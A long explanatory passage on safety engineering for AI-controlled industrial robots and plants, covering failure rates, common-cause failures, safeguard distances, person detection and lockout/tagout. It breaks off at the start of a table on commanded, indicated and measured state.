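A system has to keep working after a fault if stopping it would create a danger. Engineers call a system designed to do this *fail-operational*. The reactor has to be cooled for hours, whereas the legged robot has to balance for only the few seconds it takes to sit. A fail-operational system needs enough working parts and energy to last until the machine reaches a state that is safe without them. Until then, the machine usually runs more slowly or does less.

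For an AI system, the reduced mode can be conventional control with the AI switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to do so. An operator who has relied on the AI for years may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand, a risk the agencies also raise. A manual fallback therefore requires practice. In process plants, the handover also needs careful design.

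Frequent switching to the safe state reduces productivity. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a protective layer for Hitachi around a robot arm's learned controller. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports on 10,000 simulated scenarios in which the arm moved a workpiece while a worker entered its space. Each protective measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining the measures raised it further. The layer also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes no figures for it. That judgement is easier to accept for an arm, which loses a few seconds, than for a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown can create new hazards.

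### How rarely a safety function may fail

A gate interlock with a dead relay looks like a working one until somebody opens the gate. Engineers call this a *dangerous failure*, meaning that the safety function would not work when needed. The performance level (PL) of ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by its average number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. The safety integrity level (SIL), from the IEC's functional safety standards, uses the same measure with different bands. The PL limits below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

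| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure per | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (14 months) | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) | SIL 3 |

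SIL 4, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, is outside the range used for machinery. The long intervals between failures are averages over many machines, so no single relay has to last 114 years. If 1,000 cells run day and night, each with a stop function at the upper limit of PL d, about nine stop functions will fail dangerously in a year.

The level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. DGUV treats escape as scarcely possible if the danger arises too fast, there is no room to move away, or the danger is hard to perceive. An arm with a learned policy may take a different path each time, which makes its next movement harder to anticipate.

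The whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the contactors and brakes, has to meet the required performance level (PL). DGUV describes adding the parts' failure rates as the preferred method for checking this. Four parts that each have a dangerous failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour are individually within PL d, but their combined rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour meets only PL c.

Hourly failure rates apply when a safety function is called on more than once a year. For rarer demands, as in many process plants, engineers use IEC 61508 and the probability that the function fails when called on. If a simple function fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, it is out of action for an average fraction λT/2 of the time, which is also its average probability of failing on demand. At 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, which is within PL d, and with one test a year, the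 function would fail on about 1 demand in 1,000.

### Redundancy, diagnostic coverage and common causes

*Redundancy* means having more than one channel that can perform the safety function. If each of two channels is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time.

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If a channel fails dangerously once every 100,000 hours on average, tests with 60% coverage miss a dangerous failure about once every 250,000 hours, and tests with 99% coverage miss one about every 10 million hours. ISO 13849-1 uses both percentages in its categories of circuit structure, which are unrelated to the stop categories. According to DGUV, a Category 2 structure has one working channel and a test that must cover at least 60% of the dangerous failures in each part, while a Category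 4 structure needs 99% coverage.

The tests in a Category 2 structure must also run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is called on, unless they run at the moment of the call and prevent the hazard. An AI system can make these calls more frequent without any component failing. If a retrained policy starts to push an arm against its monitored speed limit once a minute, the monitor has to test itself at least every 0.6 seconds, and a design that was adequate for one call a day may not test often enough.

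Two channels help much less if the same event disables both. Keyence's *PL Parameters* defines a *common-cause failure* as the failure of different items from a single event, not from each other. For example, dust can coat two neighbouring sensors, or an engineer can enter the same wrong limit in both channels. ISO 13849-1 awards points for countermeasures and requires at least 65. kyawminthu20's personal-website notes, *ISO 13849-1:2023*, list 15 points for separate cable routes and 20 for different kinds of input device. The score reflects how many precautions the designers took but does not measure what share of failures would still affect both channels.

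Reaching a safe state is hard when a system relies on learned perception. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses two matching computers to watch for people near a robot. If a camera shows a person too close, the system orders a Category 1 stop. The computers exchange heartbeat signals, and one keeps protecting people while the other restarts. The design is intended to reach PL d on inexpensive hardware, assuming only one fault occurs at a time.

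That arrangement deals well with a crashed computer. But if both computers run the same trained detector, both can miss the same kneeling person even when neither has a hardware fault or misses a heartbeat. Huang and colleagues also use an LLM during design to turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into rules for the system. Those rules remain subject to engineering checks, which is essential because a misread requirement would otherwise go into both computers.

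Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* goes further and argues that engineers cannot rate AI as a safety part. Omron, which sells safety equipment, gives two reasons. Engineers normally detect faults by giving two redundant channels the same input and comparing their outputs, but two AI channels may give different outputs even when both are working properly. Functional safety also assumes a constant failure rate, whereas an AI system's error rate changes with its surroundings.

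The first reason does not apply to every model. Many image detectors give practically the same output for the same image, so the problem is instead that two copies agree even when both are wrong. The second reason is stronger. A detector tested in summer may perform worse when workers put on dark winter coats, even though no component has failed. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI, so the standard does not address this problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

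### How much a shared camera costs

The effect of a shared cause is easy to underestimate, so this example illustrates it with made-up but plausible figures. An AI controller issues a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours. That rate is ten times the upper limit for PL a, so something other than the controller has to provide the protection. A separate safety function blocks such commands but fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

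If the two kinds of failure are independent, their probabilities multiply:

1/1,000 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

Harm is then possible about once per million hours. It remains only possible, because the command still has to reach somebody.

Now suppose that the AI and the safety function use the same camera. In 5% of the AI's errors, glare or a blocked view has caused the error and also blinds the safety function. With λ for the rate of dangerous commands, β for the shared fraction and p for the safety function's own failure probability, the rate at which harm becomes possible is:

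λ × [β + (1 − β)p] = 0.001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 0.000051 per hour

That is about once per 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often. At a company with 50 such cells running continuously, the interval between dangerous events falls from over two years to about two weeks.

| Situation | Harm possible about once per |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1,000,000 hours |
| 5% of AI errors also defeat the safety function | 20,000 hours |
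| The same 5%, with a safety function ten times as reliable | 20,000 hours |
| 1% shared | 91,000 hours |
| 0.1% shared | 500,000 hours |

Making a safety function ten times as reliable makes almost no difference while 5% of the errors are shared, because the shared errors account for nearly all of the remaining danger. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help far more than better relays. Even a shared fraction of 0.1% doubles the danger compared with full independence, and a company would struggle to measure a fraction that small from its own records.

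The final safeguard must therefore not share sensors, software or reasoning with the AI. A shared sensor gives both the same blind spot, and shared software gives both the same bugs. Shared reasoning is harder to spot. For example, a second language model that reviews the first one's restart request using the same maintenance log can draw the same wrong conclusion. Independence matters just as much when someone has manipulated the AI's inputs, which can also make it issue dangerous commands.

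The AI and the safety relay can share some components without harm. If they use one power supply and it fails, the arm stops. Sharing is unsafe when a single event can both let a dangerous command through and disable the safeguard.

Separate hardware does not guarantee independence either, because the AI's actions change the surroundings that the safeguard has to sense. A palletising policy might stack boxes in front of the laser scanner that monitors the floor. The scanner and its wiring would still be separate from the AI, but the scanner could not detect a person behind the boxes. Designers therefore have to keep the scanner's field of view clear physically, for example with a barrier against boxes, or make the scanner trigger a stop when its view is blocked.

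## Detecting people before and during movement

A stop protects a person only if something triggers it in time. At a palletising cell, the trigger is usually a switch on the fence gate. But Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a robot cell does not need a fence, because laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. Each device measures one physical quantity, such as the position of a gate or the weight on a patch of floor. How well that reading shows where people are depends on the cell's layout and on what they do inside it.

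### What each device measures

| Device | What it detects | Whom it misses | A dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocked gate | Whether the gate is open | Anyone who went in before it shut | Somebody holds a spare actuator against the switch, which then reads "shut" |
| Trapped key | Whether the key is in the power switch or in the gate | Anyone still inside when the key goes back to the switch | Somebody has a duplicate key |
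| Light curtain | An object that breaks a beam between two posts | Anyone who has already walked through | A shiny surface reflects light around a person and into the receiver |
| Laser scanner | The nearest surface in each direction, in a flat slice above the floor | Anyone behind an object or above the slice, such as a worker standing on a pallet | An engineer has set the protected area too small |
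| Pressure mat | Weight on the floor | Anyone who steps over it or stands on the machine's frame | Worn contacts no longer close under a foot |

A trapped-key system can work without any wiring. Switching off the machine's power releases a key. The same key opens the gate and stays trapped in the gate's lock until somebody closes the gate. The machine cannot start without the key, so it stays off while the gate is open.

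Light curtains and scanners fail safely in dirt, since a blocked beam or a clouded window triggers a stop. Their more serious weakness is that people can get past poorly placed beams. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place safeguards, tightened the rules on this. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze says that beams may now be no more than 400 mm apart, to keep people from climbing between them. The lowest beam may be no higher than 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm, while the height needed to stop people climbing over stays at 900 mm. Two beams can't cover the 700 mm between those heights, so a grid now needs at least three. The old edition also didn't account for someone reaching under the lowest beam.

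Goods have to pass through some of these devices. For example, a finished pallet leaves the palletising cell through a light curtain, which would normally stop the arm each time. Designers therefore use *muting*, which OSHA defines as deactivating a presence-sensing device during part of the robot's cycle. While the curtain is muted, a person who walks through beside the pallet does not stop the arm. Designers can reduce this danger by using conveyor sensors that respond only to objects as long as a pallet, and by making the opening too narrow for a person and a pallet together. The muting signal should also come from those sensors rather than from an AI system's plan, because a planner that wrongly predicts a pallet would otherwise switch off the curtain.

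### A closed gate and an empty cell

The gate switch, the key and the light curtain all work at the boundary, so, like the entrance sensors in the December 2024 accident, they cannot detect a person who is already inside. ISO 13855 uses the term *whole body access* for situations where a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space. Counting people in and out is not a reliable solution because two workers can walk through an open gate together.

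A *restart interlock* keeps the machine stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset button should be in full view of the cell but out of reach from inside, because a worker could otherwise lean out and press it while still next to the arm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024) includes reset buttons among the controls that a person operates deliberately and that can immediately increase the risk. According to Erdorf, the standards used to say only that nobody should be able to reach the reset device from the danger zone. Designers must now calculate the distance, which may settle frequent factory-floor arguments about what counts as out of reach.

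If a pallet of boxes blocks the view into the cell, the person resetting it may not see someone inside. One remedy is a second button inside the cell, beside the blind spot. Someone must walk in, look behind the pallet and press it, then leave and press the outer button within a few seconds. Another remedy is a scanner or mat that covers the floor inside and prevents a reset while it detects anyone. ISO does not apply its approach distances to devices that only sense presence, because they protect people who are already inside. Their coverage matters instead, since a mat that stops half a metre short of the pallet leaves room for someone to kneel undetected.

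With personal keys, everyone who enters removes a key from a panel at the gate and keeps it, and the machine cannot restart until every key is back. If the second worker in Goseong had carried one, the robot could not have started, whatever his colleague believed. The system also fails safe if somebody goes home with a key, because the machine stays off. But it protects only people who take a key. If a visitor follows a technician through the open gate without taking one, the machine can restart with the visitor still inside once all the keys are back.

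Sometimes a person has to be inside the guarded area while the robot moves, for instance to teach it a position. OSHA describes a manual mode for this that limits the robot to 250 mm per second. The person carries an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only when held in the middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might. If an AI assistant recommends watching a repaired robot from close by, as the employee did in the fatal 2018 test run, it should specify this mode.

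### The minimum distance

A light curtain right beside the arm would be useless, because a hand would arrive before the arm had stopped. The safeguard has to be far enough away for the machine to become harmless first. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres: the shortest distance between the place where the device detects a person and the hazard. It may never be less than 100 mm.
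- K is the design speed at which a body approaches: 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds. It adds the response time of the safety-related devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.
- D_DS is the distance a person can reach over, through or under the device before it responds. The largest of these counts.
- Z covers conditions at the site, such as measurement error in a scanner or brakes that have lost some of their grip.

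Suppose a laser scanner guards the open side of the palletising cell. The scanner and safety relay take 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, with the tolerance included in those figures. Assume 850 mm for D_DS, about the length of an outstretched arm, and 100 mm for Z. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s:

S = 1,600 × 0.6 + 850 + 100 = 1,910 mm

The scanner must detect a person at least 1.91 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. Each additional tenth of a second the robot takes to stop adds 160 mm to this distance. If heavier boxes increase its stopping time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the distance grows by almost half a metre.

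Where hands can reach the hazard, the designer first calculates S using the higher value of K. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but S may not be less than 500 mm. For a finely spaced light curtain with T = 0.3 seconds and with D_DS and Z set to zero, the first calculation gives 600 mm and the second gives 480 mm, so S is 500 mm. American practice has used the lower speed for hands. OSHA (1991) gives the hand speed constant in the US rule 29 CFR 1910.217 as 63 inches per second, or about 1,600 mm/s.

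Neither value covers everyone. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies the standard only to people aged 14 and over. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.8 metres in the example's 0.6 seconds, which leaves 110 mm between the runner's body and the arm's reach. The runner's hands may already be well within that reach. Because the formula doesn't account for running, barriers have to prevent a running approach.

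The result is also only as accurate as the value of T. When engineers measure T on a new machine, they take the highest of ten readings. Ten runs of a fixed program give a fairly good measure of stopping time, but ten runs of a learned policy may not include one in which it swings a full load at maximum reach. The test should force that worst case. According to Rockford Systems' *quick reference sheet robot safety*, failure to calculate safety distances accurately, typically for mats, is one of the most common problems the company finds at robot installations. Rockford sells safeguarding, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but the error is easy to make. OSHA recommends rechecking both stopping performance and distances after installation.

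### When the robot is moving too

With a fixed safeguard, the danger zone normally covers everywhere the arm can reach, and the whole machine stops when somebody comes near. *Speed and separation monitoring* instead follows the distance between the person and the moving robot, and slows or stops the robot as the distance shrinks. Both of them may be closing the gap, so the formula needs another term. For a person whose direction of approach is unknown, Pilz gives:

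S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_SRP/CS²

S_M is how far the hazard moves before it stops. v₀ is the robot's initial speed, d is its braking deceleration, and a is its possible acceleration. t_m is the braking time, and t_SRP/CS is the response time of the safety controls, during which the robot is not yet braking.

The table uses the earlier values for D_DS and Z, and assumed values of 0.1 seconds for response time, 2,000 mm/s² for deceleration and zero for acceleration.

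| Robot speed | Time to stop (T) | Person walks | Robot moves | Distance needed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm/s | 0.225 s | 360 mm | 41 mm | 1,351 mm |
| 1,000 mm/s | 0.6 s | 960 mm | 350 mm | 2,260 mm |
| 2,000 mm/s | 1.1 s | 1,760 mm | 1,200 mm | 3,910 mm |

A robot 1.5 metres from a worker may therefore move at 250 mm/s but not at 1,000 mm/s. Slowing down helps mostly because the robot brakes in less time, so the person covers less ground before it stops. Because safety now depends on the robot's speed, OSHA says a safety function should monitor it, so a limit that exists only in the AI controller's instructions is not enough.

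The formula as Pilz prints it omits the extra braking distance that results when a robot accelerates before the brakes engage. Its last term adds only the distance gained during that acceleration. If the robot in the middle row accelerates at 2,000 mm/s² during the response time, it is moving at 1,200 mm/s when braking starts and travels 470 mm in total, while the formula gives 350 mm. The difference is small for a robot with a fixed program and a known speed. For a robot controlled by a learned policy that may speed it up at any moment, the cautious choice is to set v₀ to the highest speed the robot could have reached.

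### When contact is allowed

Some robots are designed to work so close to people that occasional contact is expected. *Power and force limiting* keeps that contact harmless. The robot may be too light and slow to injure anybody, or torque sensors in its joints may trigger a stop when it meets resistance. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, has a separate class for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only PL b.

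OSHA distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the body part can move away, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it is trapped against a fixed object. OSHA's *Robotics* cites a 1984 American government report in which a robot pinned a maintenance worker against a steel safety pole. OSHA's technical manual describes what appears to be the same accident and suggests that the pole was badly placed and created the crushing hazard.

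The limits depend on the part of the body and the kind of contact, and are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. Any contact with the face, temples or throat is to be avoided. Engineers measure both force and pressure for each foreseeable contact, because a safe force can produce an unsafe pressure. For example, a push of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 100 newtons per square centimetre through a metal corner of 1 square centimetre.

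This calculation must include the arm, its tool and whatever it is holding. A robot that handles one kind of carton can pass its contact test and stay within the limits for years. A robot with a policy for grasping items of any shape may pick up a pair of shears, and its joint sensors would not detect the difference before contact. Such a robot needs a restriction on what it may hold near people, or it must keep its distance when carrying something sharp. OSHA describes a common combination in which the robot runs fast when nobody is nearby and, as somebody approaches, slows to a speed at which contact is permissible.

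### Driverless trucks and closed zones

Different rules apply when the whole machine travels. The robot cell standard described by ISO (2025) does not cover the movement of mobile platforms, such as driverless trucks, that carry robots. ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks to detect people in their path and stop. The new ISO 13855 extends its distance calculation to moving machinery.

A truck's laser scanner stores several *protective fields*, areas of floor in front of the truck in which any object triggers a stop. The truck switches between them as it drives. A field has to be at least as long as the stopping distance:

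stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2d)

For example, a truck might have a response time of 0.3 seconds and brake at 2 m/s² when empty and 1 m/s² when loaded. From 2 m/s, it would stop within 1.6 metres empty and 2.6 metres loaded. From 0.5 m/s, it would need less than 0.3 metres even with a load. A single long detection field would stop the truck at every shelf it passed, and a single field short enough to avoid this would let the truck hit people when travelling at full speed.

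Choosing the right scanner field is itself a check of the environment state. If the controls treat a loaded truck as empty, the field is a metre too short, and the truck can hit someone even though the scanner is working correctly. The speed should therefore come from wheel sensors and the load from a fork sensor, not from the fleet software's task list. The field also allows only for the truck's own braking. A loaded truck takes 2.3 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, and a person walking towards it covers another 3.7 metres in that time. The design therefore relies on people not walking into a truck that is already braking. It also relies on the load staying within the truck's outline, because a scanner near the floor cannot detect a person's chest in the path of an overhanging beam.

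In a warehouse with hundreds of vehicles, a worker who enters to pick up a fallen item needs more protection than the scanner on each one. The fleet can close a zone around the worker in steps:

1. The worker requests entry at a gate or on a handheld device.
2. The fleet software stops sending vehicles into the zone and routes the others around it.
3. Vehicles already inside drive out, or stop and switch off their motors.
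4. Each one confirms that it is out or switched off.
5. The gate unlocks only after the last confirmation, and the zone reopens only after the worker has left and reset it.

Step 4 is the weak point because a vehicle that has lost track of its position may wrongly confirm that it is outside the zone, and one that has lost its radio link never receives the request. The gate should therefore stay locked if any confirmation is missing, and vehicles should stop when they lose contact. Adding a second safeguard, such as floor sensors or a switch that cuts drive power to the whole zone, is better still. The model that routes the traffic should not be able to reopen the zone.

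### Cameras that recognise people

A camera can cover a whole cell, including the space inside the boundary, and can in principle tell a person from a pallet. ISO standards already cover two types of camera system, neither of which has to recognise what has entered. One responds when something hides part of a known reference pattern, and the other uses stereo vision to measure distance from two viewpoints.

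A learned detector instead scores each candidate region of an image by how much it resembles a person, and the system treats any region that scores below a threshold as not a person. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also makes the robot stop for objects such as coats on hooks. A real person tends to score lower when a pallet hides everything but a shoulder, or when darkness or glare obscures their outline. People who are kneeling or lying down also tend to score lower because they look unlike the standing and walking figures common in training images.

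Kneeling, partial cover and poor light are common in the work that leads to accidents. Suppose that 1,000 people enter a cell, 990 of them upright and ten kneeling to clear a jam. A detector that finds everyone who is upright and nine of the ten who are kneeling finds 99.9% of people overall, but it misses one in ten of those most likely to be near the arm. A useful test would report misses separately for each posture, degree of cover and level of light.

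Per-image results can also mislead, because misses in successive images are not independent. A man kneeling behind a pallet looks almost the same in each image, so a detector that misses him once may go on missing him until he stands up. If a detector missed a person in 5% of images and each miss were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The real probability can be much higher.

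A blocked safety scanner reports an obstacle, but a learned detector that recognises nothing reports an empty floor. Designers can reverse the detector's default by requiring positive evidence that the floor is clear. The system then compares each view with the known shape of the empty cell, and treats every unexplained object as a person and every hidden area as occupied. It will stop more often, but it will no longer miss a person because of an unusual posture.

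### Safety rules as executable checks

Huang and colleagues published their two-computer prototype in April 2026. The LLM that helped to turn ISO 13849-1 into rules during design has no part in the decision while the robot runs. The computers check this rule instead:

safe if d(t) ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset

Here d(t) is the measured distance between the person and the robot, and v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other. T_stop is the time from camera exposure to the safety decision. The offset accounts for the robot's braking, with a suggested value of 1.5 times its longest braking distance. The floor has three zones. The robot runs at full speed when people are far away, slows when they come closer and stops when they enter the innermost zone.

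Each computer issues its own safety signals, discards all but the newest images and monitors the other's voltage and heartbeat. The tests covered 10,000 processing cycles across three scenes: one worker in clear view, one partly hidden and a group of two or more. The average delay was 35 to 40 milliseconds and the longest was 58. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 92 mm during the longest delay, which is small compared with the distances above.

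The researchers also introduced faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The system responded to a sensor failure only after it had lasted two seconds, a threshold chosen to filter out brief disturbances. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so protection depends on the other computer still receiving good images. During a 40-second restart, only one computer is working.

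A more serious weakness is that the distance rule allows too little for how far a person walks while the arm brakes. The arm in the earlier example brakes from 1,000 mm/s in 0.5 seconds over 250 mm. The person covers 800 mm in that time, but the suggested offset adds only 125 mm. With the longest measured delay, the rule accepts a separation of about 530 mm, while the ISO 13855 method requires about 1,200 mm even without its allowances for reach and measurement error. An engineer can correct the offset, but only after noticing that it is too small. The LLM's source was a standard on control systems, and the distance calculation is in a different standard.

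Huang and colleagues measured the speed of person detection but did not report how many people the detector missed, even in the scene with the partly hidden worker. They did test accuracy on two more ambitious tasks, recognising abnormal objects and abnormal behaviour, using a separate workstation. Their score was the probability of ranking a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one object dataset scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. These functions are far from ready to control a stop. The researchers present the design as a path towards certification and do not claim to have achieved it.

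### Warnings and permissions

Whether a camera with an unknown miss rate is acceptable depends on what its output can change.

| What the camera's output does | If it misses a person |
|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm or alerts a supervisor | Nobody gets the warning, but the scanner still stops the robot |
| Slows the robot below the speed the scanner allows | The robot keeps its usual speed, and the scanner still stops it |
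| Lets the robot go faster when the area looks clear | The robot may reach the person too fast for the remaining safeguards |
| Confirms that a cell is empty before a reset | The robot restarts with somebody inside |

In the first two rows, the camera adds to a system that is safe without it. In the last two, the camera's output allows the robot to do something dangerous, so the camera performs a safety function and needs the performance level required for the risk.

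NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes products on both sides of this line. Cameras mounted on the building cover blind corners and high racks that a robot's own sensors cannot, and they can raise alerts when something blocks the view. In one design for loading trailers, cameras set up a virtual fence around an autonomous forklift. The forklift runs at full speed when the cameras detect no workers, so a worker they miss could face a faster machine. NVIDIA says that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected this safety concept. Inspection of a concept is weaker evidence than certification of a finished product, and neither shows how often the cameras at a particular loading dock miss somebody crouching in a dark trailer. Until a site has that evidence, it can use the cameras only to slow the forklift down and rely on certified sensors to decide when it may speed up.

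## Proving that equipment is isolated, and AI advice to technicians

The safeguards described so far stop a machine when somebody comes near it. When a technician has to reach inside, the machine must also be unable to move, drop its load or give a shock until the work is finished. More than half of the robot-related deaths Layne counted happened during maintenance.

American workplaces use a method called *lockout/tagout*. The technician cuts the machine off from every source of energy, locks each cut-off point and then proves that no dangerous energy is left.

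### Lockout, step by step

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the federal rule numbered 29 CFR 1910.147, sets out six steps and requires employers to follow them in order. On the palletising cell they would go like this:

1. The technician finds out what kinds of energy the cell holds, how much of each there is and how to control it. Here these are the electricity for the motors, the compressed air, and the weight of the raised arm and its box.
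2. The technician shuts the cell down in the normal, orderly way, so that the stop does not create a hazard of its own.
3. The technician operates every *energy isolating device*. This is a mechanical device that physically blocks energy, such as the main disconnect switch or the valve on the air line.
4. Each person doing the work fixes a lock to each of these devices. The lock holds the device in the off position and identifies its owner.
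5. The technician gets rid of stored energy by venting the hoses, lowering or propping the arm, and discharging the capacitors in the motor drives. If dangerous energy could build up again, the checks have to continue until the work is finished or the danger has gone.
6. Before starting work, the technician verifies that the isolation has succeeded.

A tag is only a warning label and, in the rule's words, "may evoke a false sense of security". An employer may rely on tags alone if the device can't take a lock, or if the employer can show that tags protect people as well as locks would.

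Step 6 usually begins with an attempt to start the machine. If someone has locked the wrong switch, the arm moves while everybody is still outside the fence. The separate federal rule on electrical work, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), requires a qualified person to operate the controls or otherwise verify that the equipment cannot restart.

A machine can also fail to start for reasons unrelated to the lock. If the gate is open, the interlock blocks the start, so pressing the button doesn't show whether the disconnect switch has cut the power. The fault that stopped the palletiser may also keep it from starting. An arm that stays still may hold stored energy. Trying to start the machine is a good way to catch a mistake, but proving that it is isolated requires measurement.

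Before power is restored, somebody inspects the machine and checks that everyone is clear, and then each person removes their own lock. If a lock's owner has gone home, the employer may have the lock removed only after verifying that the owner is not on the site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the owner knows that the lock was removed before they start work there again.

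To run a test in the middle of a repair, technicians clear the tools, get everyone out, remove the locks, run the test, then isolate and lock everything again. An AI assistant that suggests a quick test run should give all of those steps, including the last one.

### Testing the meter as well as the circuit

A voltage meter reads zero on a dead circuit, but also on a live one if its battery is flat, its fuse has blown or one of its leads has broken. Electricians therefore test the meter on a source they know to be live, then test the circuit they want to work on, then test the meter on the live source again. The first test shows that the meter works, and the third shows that it didn't fail after the first and make a live circuit look dead.

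The electrical rule requires these meter checks only above 600 volts. Lower voltages can also kill, so it makes sense to do the checks every time. A generator procedure from Keene State College, for example, starts its voltage test by verifying that the tester works.

The rule also requires the test to cover the parts that workers will be exposed to and to check for *backfeed*, which is voltage from another source, such as a standby generator. On a three-phase motor, electricians measure between each pair of conductors and from each conductor to earth. They need the measurements to earth because backfeed can put two live conductors at the same voltage, and the reading between them is then zero.

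Under the same rule, workers have to treat a circuit as live if somebody has switched it off but not locked or tagged it. This assumption is also a sensible default for an AI assistant.

### When the power has to stay on

Locking out a machine for every small job would keep stopping production. According to EHS Today, the lockout rule would have been infeasible without an exception, and OSHA named replacing a worn cutting insert in a tool holder as a job that needs flexibility. The rule therefore exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. OSHA has explained that a job must meet all of these conditions to be exempt.

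The exception doesn't apply when a worker kneels within reach of the palletiser's arm to clear a crushed box and only a fault message keeps the arm from moving, because the worker has no effective protection. This is true even if workers clear boxes daily, which arguably makes the job routine.

Relying on the wrong alternative to lockout can lead to serious injury. In its instructions to inspectors, OSHA describes a worker who trusted a light curtain while servicing a machine in inch mode, in which it moves a little at a time. Some light curtains do not work in that mode. The machine started unexpectedly, causing an amputation. In the same instructions, OSHA treats lubrication and simple adjustments as jobs that workers can often do behind production guards, while replacing a valve or gauge requires lockout.

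Robots make it harder to decide when lockout is required, because so much of the work on them, such as programming, needs power. Patrick Davison of the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body, told Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, that nobody can agree on what lockout is and when to use it. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, estimated that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need the power on at some point. His estimate is a guess from experience, without data to support it, but it is consistent with the accidents in which somebody was trying to find a fault.

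Taubitz also argued that the rule requires control of hazardous energy, not zero energy. This is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves open what counts as control. OSHA's definition of an isolating device excludes push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit. Some employers say modern safety circuits are just as good as isolating devices.

OSHA has accepted that argument at least once. *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for public comment, describes an exemption OSHA gave Nucor, a Connecticut steel mill, in 2016. The mill wanted to use a trapped key and monitored safety relays instead of a locked disconnect switch while workers ground the rolls of a mill stand. OSHA evaluated the whole system and agreed for that task only. Workers controlled the key through a group lockbox, they could try to start the machine to check the isolation,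 and a fault such as a welded relay contact would be detected.

OSHA planned to publish a proposed update to the rule by November 2026 that would probably cover computer-based controls, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. Even so, the Nucor exemption is a poor precedent for letting software keep a machine stopped, because the mill's workers kept a physical key under their own control.

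### Commanded, indicated and measured state

The claim that a valve is shut can rest on three kinds of evidence. The *commanded state* is what the controller ordered. The *indicated state* is what a lamp, screen or database shows. The *measured state* is an instrument's reading of the physical quantity that could hurt someone. The indicated state may come from a measurement, or it may only repeat the command.

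At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water flow that normally removed its heat. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. According to BTW Media, the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received an electrical command to close. Coolant escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed another valve further along the pipe.

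Other instruments pointed to the leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation in the containment building was rising, its sump was filling and the coolant pressure was falling. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures helped keep the staff from recognising the plant's real condition, and that their training had left them unprepared. In its view, the accident should have been a minor incident. The light was therefore one of several causes, but it matters for software because an AI system that reads the same signal under the label "relief valve: closed" has even less reason to doubt it than the operators had. The label doesn't show where the signal came from.

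| Fact to establish | Commanded | Indicated | Measured |
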